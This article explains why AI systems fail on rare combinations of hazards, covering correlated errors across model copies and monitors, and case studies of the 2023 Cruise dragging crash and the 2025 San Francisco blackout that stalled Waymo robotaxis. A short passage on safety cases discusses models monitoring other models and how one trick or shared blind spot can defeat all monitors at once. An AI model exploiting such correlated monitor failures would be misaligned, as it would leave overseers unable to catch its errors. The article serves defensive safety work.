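# Designing AI systems for rare combinations of hazardous conditions

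## What a rare combination is and why learned systems miss it

Many serious accidents happen when several conditions that designers had dealt with one at a time occur together. Each condition may be ordinary, or at least foreseeable, but the combination is dangerous. Nuclear, offshore and aviation engineers have long had rules for choosing which combinations a design must survive. Such rules are new for artificial intelligence. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the bodies that write safety standards are only starting to deal with software that learns from data.

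An imaginary driverless taxi slows down in heavy storms. At a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark, it stops and asks a remote operator how to proceed. If it loses the data link to the operator, it pulls over. Each response is sensible on its own. When all three conditions occur at once, the car stops at the junction, sends a question that nobody receives, and then has to pull over in rain that hides the kerb.

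The vocabulary for such cases comes mostly from safety engineering.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm if nothing prevents it | Dark traffic lights at a busy junction |
| Rare combination | Two or more conditions that seldom occur together and are dangerous jointly, though each alone may be harmless or well handled | A storm, dark lights and a lost data link in the same hour |
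| Dependence | One condition makes another more likely, so their probabilities do not simply multiply | Storms bring down power lines, so lights fail more often in storms |
| Common cause | One event that produces several of the conditions, or disables several safeguards, at once | A power cut that darkens the lights and silences the phone masts |
| Operating domain (in road automation, "operational design domain") | The set of conditions in which a system is meant to work | City streets, day and night, in any weather short of snow |
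| Exposure | The total hours, miles or queries over which a system, or a whole fleet, can meet a given condition | 4,000 cars driving 7.5 hours a day each: 30,000 hours a day |
| Fallback | What a system does when it cannot continue normally | Pulling over, or asking a human |

### What dependence does to the numbers

Suppose that storms, dark lights and lost data links are each present in 1 hour out of 1,000. If they are independent, so that knowing about one tells nothing about the others, their probabilities multiply:

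1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

All three coincide in one hour in a billion. Now suppose instead that a storm knocks out the lights with probability 0.5 and the data link with probability 0.2, and that within a storm these two failures have nothing further to do with each other:

1/1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1/10,000

The combination is now 100,000 times as frequent, but the frequency of each single condition can stay the same. The lights can still be dark in 1 hour in 1,000, with half of those hours falling in storms. The link can still be down in 1 hour in 1,000, with a fifth of those hours in storms. An analyst who kept a separate log for each condition would find the same three frequencies in either case, and would have to compare the logs hour by hour to notice the difference.

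A fleet that runs 30,000 hours a day needs about 33,000 days, or about 90 years, to accumulate a billion hours. At these rates, it would meet the combination once in that time if the conditions were independent, and three times a day if they were dependent.

The average of three times a day is misleading if all the cars work in one city under the same weather. Such a fleet has about 1,250 cars on the road at any moment. If the storm, the power cut and the lost link each cover the whole city, they coincide for a little under one hour a year, and all 1,250 cars face them at once. Any fallback that relies on a limited number of human operators has to cope with that hour.

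Fleets of this size exist. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the robotaxi company Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. At 7.5 hours a day per car, that is 30,000 hours a day. With 20,000 cars working the same hours, the dependent combination would occur fifteen times a day on average, and even the one-in-a-billion version would occur about once every 18 years.

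### Why learning makes it worse

Engineers build a machine-learning component by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until it makes few errors on a set of examples, the training data. The National Academies committee points out that these examples take the place of the written specification that ordinary software has, and that nobody can collect examples for every combination of inputs. The specification is therefore always incomplete, and safety depends on the component responding sensibly to combinations the examples leave out.

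Recorded data has the largest gaps where conditions coincide. On the figures above, 10,000 hours of recorded driving contain on average ten hours of storm, ten of dark lights and ten of lost link. In the independent case, they almost certainly contain no hour with all three. In the dependent case, they contain one such hour on average, but because storm hours come in runs, a real data set is likely to have either none or several from the same night.

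A model that has seen each part of a combination can still fail on the combination. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures that vary in two labelled ways, such as digit and colour, and withheld some of the pairings. When each attribute had three values and training included two of the three pairings for each value, the classifiers were nearly perfect on pairings they had seen, but digit recognition fell by around 78% on the others. Some attributes held up much better, with drops of as little as 3%. In a sparser setting, with one pairing per value, training on four times as many pictures of the same pairings still left drops of 60 to 80%. Adding more pairings helped more. Once training covered more than about three quarters of all pairings, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the data sets.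 Large collections from the internet do not supply that variety by themselves. In LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images, most of the noun–adjective pairs that the researchers checked never occur, and even a plausible pair such as "melted apple" is rare or missing.

The experiments in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) partly point the other way. Researchers inserted handwritten characters into the training data so that each kind of character appeared exactly once. Some models then gave correct answers on test cases containing two of these characters together, if they had memorised the single examples and their design allowed them to combine them. So a learned system does not necessarily fail on combinations it has not seen. But both sets of experiments test whether a model gives the right labels or answers when familiar elements appear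 in new combinations. The taxi at the dark junction may recognise the storm, the lights and the lost link and still have no good response to the three together.

Learned systems can also miss rare combinations because training usually minimises the average error over the training examples, which weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a combination makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, an adjustment that makes the model fail on every one of them raises the average error by only 0.01 percentage points. If the same adjustment removes errors from 0.02% of the ordinary examples, the average error falls and the training procedure keeps the adjustment. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) makes this argument about medicine, where rare genetic syndromes and atypical drug responses may each account for less than 1% of cases but matter a great deal to the patients who have them. Navaie (2026) argues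 in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an excellent average score can hide rare, severe failures, and that the 0.1% of cases a system failed are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

To counter the averaging, the National Academies committee recommends dividing the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, setting a separate accuracy target for each, and engineering the training data to meet those targets. This stops the procedure from trading accuracy in a rare scenario for accuracy in a common one, but only if the rare scenario is in the catalogue.

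Rarity is also an imperfect guide to where a model will fail. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) studied models that steer through city streets and classed episodes as hard based on the model's own errors. About 5% of all episodes were hard, compared with 14% of rare ones. But about three quarters of the hard episodes were not rare, so a team that looked only for rare episodes would miss most of the hard ones.

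A system that cannot handle every condition could detect when it is outside the conditions it can handle and switch to its fallback, but the detector is usually a learned component too. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather, which might use satellite positioning to establish where it is and a camera to check for fog. If the camera software makes a mistake, the fog check will be wrong as well. Fog can also cause two failures at once, because it may both hide an obstacle and degrade the image the car uses to detect fog.

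Novelty detectors compare a new object with the model's internal representation of known ones, but a network learns to represent only the features its training task required. If no vehicle in the training data ever moved sideways, the network may not represent sideways movement, and the detector will then treat a sliding lorry as an ordinary one. Designers cannot easily fix this by collecting examples of novelties, because they will usually want to train the main model on those examples, which are then no longer new. Rare combinations seem especially hard for such a detector to catch, because every part of the scene is familiar and only the combination is new. The committee adds that estimating a novelty detector's error rate requires assuming that known novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

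Finally, a fleet normally runs many copies of one model, and copies share their blind spots. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They let copies of a model bet on the answers to questions and recorded which copies were wrong on which questions. If the errors of N copies have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

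N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, the formula gives about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4 here, and the measured value stayed there from 5 copies to 40. Part of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a late training stage that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The models were fairly small and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may inflate these values, but one would expect copies to be correlated in any case. In a robotaxi fleet, a thousand cars at a thousand dark junctions are therefore much closer to repeating one decision than to making a thousand independent ones.

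### Distribution shift, attack and the unforeseeable

Three other problems get mixed up with rare combinations, and they call for different defences.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. The National Academies committee names several causes. The training data may omit part of the operating domain or come from a simulator that differs from reality. The mix of cases may also change, as when a hospital that treats many veterans adopts a system trained at a university hospital. A rare combination can occur without any such change, even if the weather, the power grid and the phone network all behave exactly as they did when the data were recorded. The theory behind machine learning assumes one fixed distribution, and the committee stresses that the theory breaks down when the distribution changes. But even when the distribution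 stays fixed, a system can have a low average error and still fail completely in one hour out of 10,000. Shift and rare combinations overlap when a change makes a rarely seen condition common or links conditions that used to be independent.

Deliberate attacks differ from accidents because the attacker chooses the input. An attacker can arrange a combination that chance would produce only once in 90 years, so the frequency arithmetic no longer applies. Attackers can also use inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally. For example, changes too small for the eye to see can make an image classifier label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats robustness to attackers and robustness to unusual events as separate research problems, but suggests that hardening a system against worst-case attacks may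 also help it withstand worst-case accidents.

Rare combinations differ from events that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as a new disease or a new kind of vehicle. The individual conditions in a rare combination can be listed, even if there are too many possible combinations to write out. Engineers can therefore measure how often each condition occurs, ask what could cause two of them at once, and build tests. The popular term "black swan" obscures this difference. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for once-in-a-century events, but their examples of rare cases on the road include a stop sign held upside down by a traffic officer, printed on a shirt or mounted on the side of a bus, all of which a thoughtful driver could foresee.

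### Tolerating single failures

The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier it considered, on a standard test as of the end of 2024, with the error rate of one in a billion that is commonly required of safety-critical systems. The nominal gap is a factor of thirty million, but the two figures have different units. The first is measured per image, while the aviation version of the second, as Navaie gives it, is measured in catastrophic failures per flight-hour. Navaie also warns against using one in a billion as a numerical target for AI alignment, where nobody has the base rates to support it. The committee concludes that better learning alone will not close the gap, so engineers have to build a system that meets the required rate even though its individual parts cannot.

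A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can never show that every copy of an AI system will always behave safely, because a large deployment receives far more inputs than any evaluation, and some rare input may trigger a disastrous response. They compare this to a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing but will snap in some car once enough have been sold. Car designers therefore give each wheel its own brake, so that a car with one broken cable can still stop. Clymer and colleagues recommend similar redundancy for AI. For example, one model could act while others watch it, so that several would have to fail at once before anyone was harmed.

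This seems right, but only if the failures are independent. Six independent components that are each wrong 3% of the time would all be wrong together in less than one case in a billion. If fog blinds all six and is present in 1 hour out of 1,000, they fail together that often, and sixty components that fog also blinds would do no better. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to list the possible causes of correlated failure, such as similar training data or a single trick that fools all the monitors, and to show that each is unlikely. Their own list leaves out ordinary inputs that happen to cause errors in all the models because the models are similar internally. They expected developers to rule this out easily by training the models to behave differently.

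Later measurements make that look optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models may become less useful as backups for one another as they improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looked for pairs that fail differently. It estimated how similar two models are from how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their written answers, then compared the models' mistakes on unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, shared error averaged 0.167 among the most similar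 pairs of its 38 models and 0.086, about half as much, among the least similar. None of these models was trained to fail differently from the others, so what Clymer and colleagues hoped for may still be possible, but using models from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail differently.

Partial independence can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment using programs written by AI agents with different models and programming languages. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. The researchers in the new study ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if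 the programs failed independently. Many of these joint failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which all the programs shared. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The other 5,452 groups must therefore have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a single program. All 48 programs had already passed the same 200-case acceptance test, so its results could not be used to identify the groups that would fail.

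## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, San Francisco, 2023

A fallback can itself be a hazard. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after many kinds of collision. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

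Most of the public evidence comes from investigators Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to a California regulator, with Exponent's heavily redacted. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

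### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the signal, and crossed in front of the robotaxi first. The times below, from Exponent's reconstruction, count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

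| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves it for the Nissan's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops there because oncoming traffic blocks her way | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
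| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave it in time. She did, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths that the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the software compared each path with the robotaxi's route but did not account for a possible collision between the woman and the Nissan.

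The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, during which the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. The robotaxi finally braked for an unidentified object in its lane, which Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible person.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, but the firm's own figures seem to contradict this. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have stopped the car just in time. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, when the robotaxi was still roughly 23 metres from the point of impact. Software that braked for a crash in the next lane would therefore have had about two seconds to issue the command. She landed in the robotaxi's own lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact, so software that waited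 until then had no time to spare.

The comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent estimates that at night people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and the car needed more than a second after that to brake to a stop. An ordinary driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

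### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit and where. As a precaution, it counted anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person, so it made no difference at this stage that the software no longer recognised the woman as a pedestrian.

The software misjudged which side of the car had taken the impact. It inferred this from the woman's tracked position just before contact, but she was so low and close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picked up only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. As a result, it looked for a stopping place in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have done for a frontal impact.

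The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed stopped. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the car's position, so the car drove on. Apparently it would have stayed stopped if only one of these errors had occurred.

A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and its wheels turned at different speeds, which triggered a stop meant for malfunctions. According to Quinn Emanuel, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

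Pulling over is often sensible after a collision. A car left standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis in their way. Koopman suspects that this pressure shaped the design, though the investigators give no such reason. The car was trying to reach what regulators call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a safer option is available. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Cruise's software treated its estimate of the woman's position as certain.

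The two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm of dragging them, and B the harm of blocking the lane until a human has checked. Moving is justified only if

p × D < B, or p < B/D

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. The software could not rule out a higher risk because the car had a poor view of the ground next to its bumper, so the car should have waited.

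The car might not have had to wait long for help. Remote staff in Arizona connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman thinks a brief wait for them is justified regardless of public pressure to clear the road. Stopping to ask for help can fail when a whole fleet does it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, but here a single car needed one operator's attention.

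### Linked conditions, in a particular order

At least five conditions had to coincide for the robotaxi to drag the pedestrian: she was stranded in the next lane, a driver did not brake, she was thrown towards the robotaxi, the robotaxi misjudged where it had hit her, and its map was wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions would greatly underestimate the chance of the combination, because several of them shared a cause.

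The green light started the two cars moving side by side and also released the oncoming traffic that stranded the woman between lanes. The Nissan's impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, disrupted the tracking, and left her low on the ground, where the lidar had a poor view. This made a wrong estimate of her position much more likely than after an ordinary collision. Only the map error seems unrelated to the rest. It looks like a latent failure, one that has already happened but that nobody has noticed, and it presumably affected any Cruise car that tried to stop at that spot.

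The order of events also mattered. The software classified the impact using tracking data recorded just before it, so losing track of the woman led to the wrong response only because it happened before the impact. If the robotaxi had still been tracking her when it hit her and lost her afterwards, it should have registered a frontal impact and stayed still. The link to the remote staff also worked, but it opened after the car had begun to move. A hazard analysis that records only whether each condition is present would not distinguish the actual order of events from a safer one.

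### Could a designer have foreseen it?

Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars in service. Koopman (2024) counters in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it is "quite foreseeable" for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

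The two sides are describing the event at different levels of detail. Nobody could have been expected to write down the whole sequence, with the Nissan's swerve, the raised leg and the mislabelled lane edge. Almost any accident looks unprecedented if the description is long enough. But a designer does not need the whole sequence, and could have written these four lines before the crash:

- A person in the next lane may suddenly enter ours, by running or because a car hits them.
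- After a collision, a person may be under the car.
- Close to the bumper, the sensors may put a person in the wrong place.
- The map may be wrong about where the car can stop.

The first line is a reason to slow down near a stranded pedestrian, even if nobody predicts that another car will throw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman observes that the woman might instead have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the robotaxi. The other three are reasons to keep the car stopped after it hits something that might be a person, until someone has checked. Cruise's software already treated unidentified objects as people and made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its designers had not allowed for the software misidentifying the type of impact. Koopman adds that nobody outside Cruise knows whether the company had missed this risk or had listed and accepted it.

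Such lists are easier to write in hindsight. A designer could add thousands of lines to these four, and a car that stopped for every one of them would never get anywhere. This objection has some force against the first line, because slowing down for every pedestrian in a neighbouring lane would lengthen every trip. It is weak against the other three, which apply only after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, later reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise about encounters with pedestrians and behaviour after collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury. A rule to stay still after hitting a person would have held up traffic five times. Extending the rule to unidentified objects would have raised that number, but cars do not often hit anything.

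Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) called the crash a "singular incident" but estimated that, without a fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman points out that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so an event can be rare on that scale and still be an unacceptable risk. A fleet that averages 10 mph and runs 30,000 hours a day covers 300,000 miles a day, so at Cruise's estimated rates it would have such a collision once every one to eleven months. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to produce the estimate. The company could probably have done the same work before the crash if someone had raised the question.

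A similar hazard arose in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary robotaxi belonging to another company, Zoox, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), its software could lose track of a person lying next to a car that was stationary or barely moving. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

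Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, and it cited this system as a reason the risk did not arise at higher speeds. So Zoox had provided for a person on the ground after a collision at speed, but not fully for one who fell beside a stationary car. This supports Koopman's view that the hazard belongs on the list, and it shows that the wording matters. "A person may be under the car after a collision" covers the Cruise crash, but the Zoox case needs something closer to "a person may be on the ground beside or under the car whenever it is about to move".

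### The recall and the end of the service

On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. One ground, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, was that the vehicles were not safe for public operation. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. Two days later, it paused its driverless cars everywhere.

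The suspension is weak evidence of what regulators thought of the fallback's design, because it was also a response to Cruise's conduct. The DMV accused the company of not disclosing that the car moved again after its first stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff probably played the full video at their first meeting with the DMV, over a faulty internet connection, but never mentioned the dragging. Koopman thinks the DMV's sense of having been misled influenced the suspension more than the crash itself did. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. The woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

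In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. The company said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision. It did not address the acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or the failure to anticipate a crash in the next lane. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and noting that Cruise had ceased operations and no longer had automated cars on public roads.

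## The San Francisco power cut that stopped a robotaxi fleet, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Many were waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross, and they had sent more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly. The car in the Cruise crash should have waited for a human before moving, but during the power cut, waiting was a hazard because so many cars did it at once.

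### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits to carry passengers, asked Waymo what had happened. At a meeting on 9 January 2026, the company's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the figures in a filing to the commission. Most of the times below come from that filing. The mayor's messages and Waymo's statement to the press come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle.

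| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts bringing cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Requests for human confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a robotaxi is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
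| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or call them back |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells Lurie that every location the city reported is clear |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo reported no notable trouble before 5 pm. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", just as the city went dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She may have meant nightfall, which came shortly before 5 pm, rather than the start of the power cut.

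Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The commission counts a stop of that length if the car cannot proceed without outside help. Several accounts mistook the stops for cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and one from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

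Waymo cautioned that the count may include stops caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving, or waiting behind a stationary vehicle, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop by hand. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, some of which had already parked out of the way.

These caveats are reasonable, but the count also omits stops shorter than two minutes and gives a two-minute stop the same weight as an hour-long one. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

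Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, said the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made at least 5,400 crossings without a long stop. A test of one car at one dark junction would therefore probably have gone well.

### How one event reached every car

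Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases, such as blackouts, a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution. They worked in smaller outages, when few cars would have reached a dark signal at the same moment.

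The agents are an additional safeguard for any single car, but all the cars in a fleet share them. The substation fire was a common cause of both the uncertainty and the shortage of agents to resolve it, because it created the uncertainty at hundreds of places at once. It also cut the power at Waymo's own facilities.

The power cut may also have disabled the data link. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, the 5G mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. In its filing, Waymo does not mention a network failure and blames the number of requests. In the days after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered both explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that a total loss of wireless communication would have left the cars without help, and that the industry is poor at sorting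 and assigning requests once they exceed its capacity.

The two failures should look different on the street. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. This matches the CBS account, in which most of the cars that lost contact pulled over and parked. A car that was connected but got no answer apparently had no such instruction and stayed at the junction. Both failures may have occurred, but the backlog better explains the blocked junctions.

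A designer could close this gap by treating a late answer like a lost link. The driverless-lorry company Aurora told the same senator that its lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason. A time limit would not have solved everything in San Francisco, because a car in a jammed junction may have nowhere to pull over. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to release the cars in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately cannot work out that order.

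### A queue that fills up

The following example is illustrative, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took to answer. The company told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Suppose that all 70 are free to help San Francisco and that each request takes 30 seconds. Each agent then clears two requests a minute:

70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute

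Suppose also that all 829 cars are in the affected area at once and that each meets a dark signal every two minutes. The fleet then makes about 415 crossings a minute. If a share *p* of the crossings prompts a request, the agents fall behind when

415 × p > 140, or p > 0.34

So the system copes until about a third of crossings prompt a request. Beyond that point a queue forms, but it does not grow for ever, because a waiting car reaches no new signals and sends no new requests. If *W* cars are waiting or talking to an agent, the queue levels off when the remaining cars send exactly as many requests as the agents can clear:

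p × (829 − W) / 2 = 140

The average wait is then *W*/140 minutes.

| Share of crossings that prompt a request | Cars stopped at any moment | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no queue) | about 50 | 30 seconds |
| 40% | about 130 | 55 seconds |
| 50% | about 270 | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| 100% | about 550 | 3 minutes 55 seconds |

Raising the share from 25% to 50% makes the wait almost four times as long and stops more than five times as many cars. The example leaves out the traffic jams that the stopped cars would cause, which would delay other robotaxis and other people on the road.

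The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If other cities keep half of the agents busy, it falls to about a sixth of crossings. If agents answer each request in 10 seconds, 70 of them can clear 420 requests a minute, enough for every crossing. Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies, which would reduce the load. The example therefore cannot establish what happened on 20 December, but it shows how a fleet can seem well staffed until shortly before it stops.

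Ordinary records would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the cars normally send an average of 40 requests a minute, independently of one another. The standard deviation would be about 6, so 140 requests in a minute would be almost 16 standard deviations above the average. An analyst using this model would conclude that 70 agents could never be overwhelmed. Waymo told Markey that it plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from projected mileage. That should work well for a normal Saturday, but a power cut makes the requests depend on one another, and the records contain very few such days.

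### Blocked fire engines and a busy hotline

SFCTA counted at least three robotaxis that directly hindered emergency services. The incidents included an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo has confirmed less. It told the commission that emergency crews had moved two cars by hand, and in January its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed them. The accounts are compatible, since a car can delay an ambulance without anyone moving it by hand. KQED reported that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

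City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the company blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from the cars. The hotline is meant for when a car is stuck and in the way, but it adds little protection if it slows down for the same reason that many cars are stuck at once. Passengers had similar trouble. One gave up on customer support after about three minutes and left the car to walk, according to Fortune (2025).

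### Waymo's fixes and California's new rules

By the end of January, Waymo had made two main changes. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said in March that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

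Cutting the number of requests makes more sense than answering them all. In the queue example, Waymo would need about 208 agents to handle a request at every crossing, three times as many as it has, and most would be idle on a normal day. But the fix removes the human check in the conditions for which Waymo had kept it. The main evidence that the cars can manage alone is the 7,000 crossings, though agents had confirmed some of those. The fix also needs a working link to tell the cars about the blackout, and it deals with only one of the events that could make a whole fleet request help.

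California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They were not simply a response to the power cut: the state had been drafting them since 2024, and a law passed that year already required several of them. Two set deadlines for emergencies:

- From 1 July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, as the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains.
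- When officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

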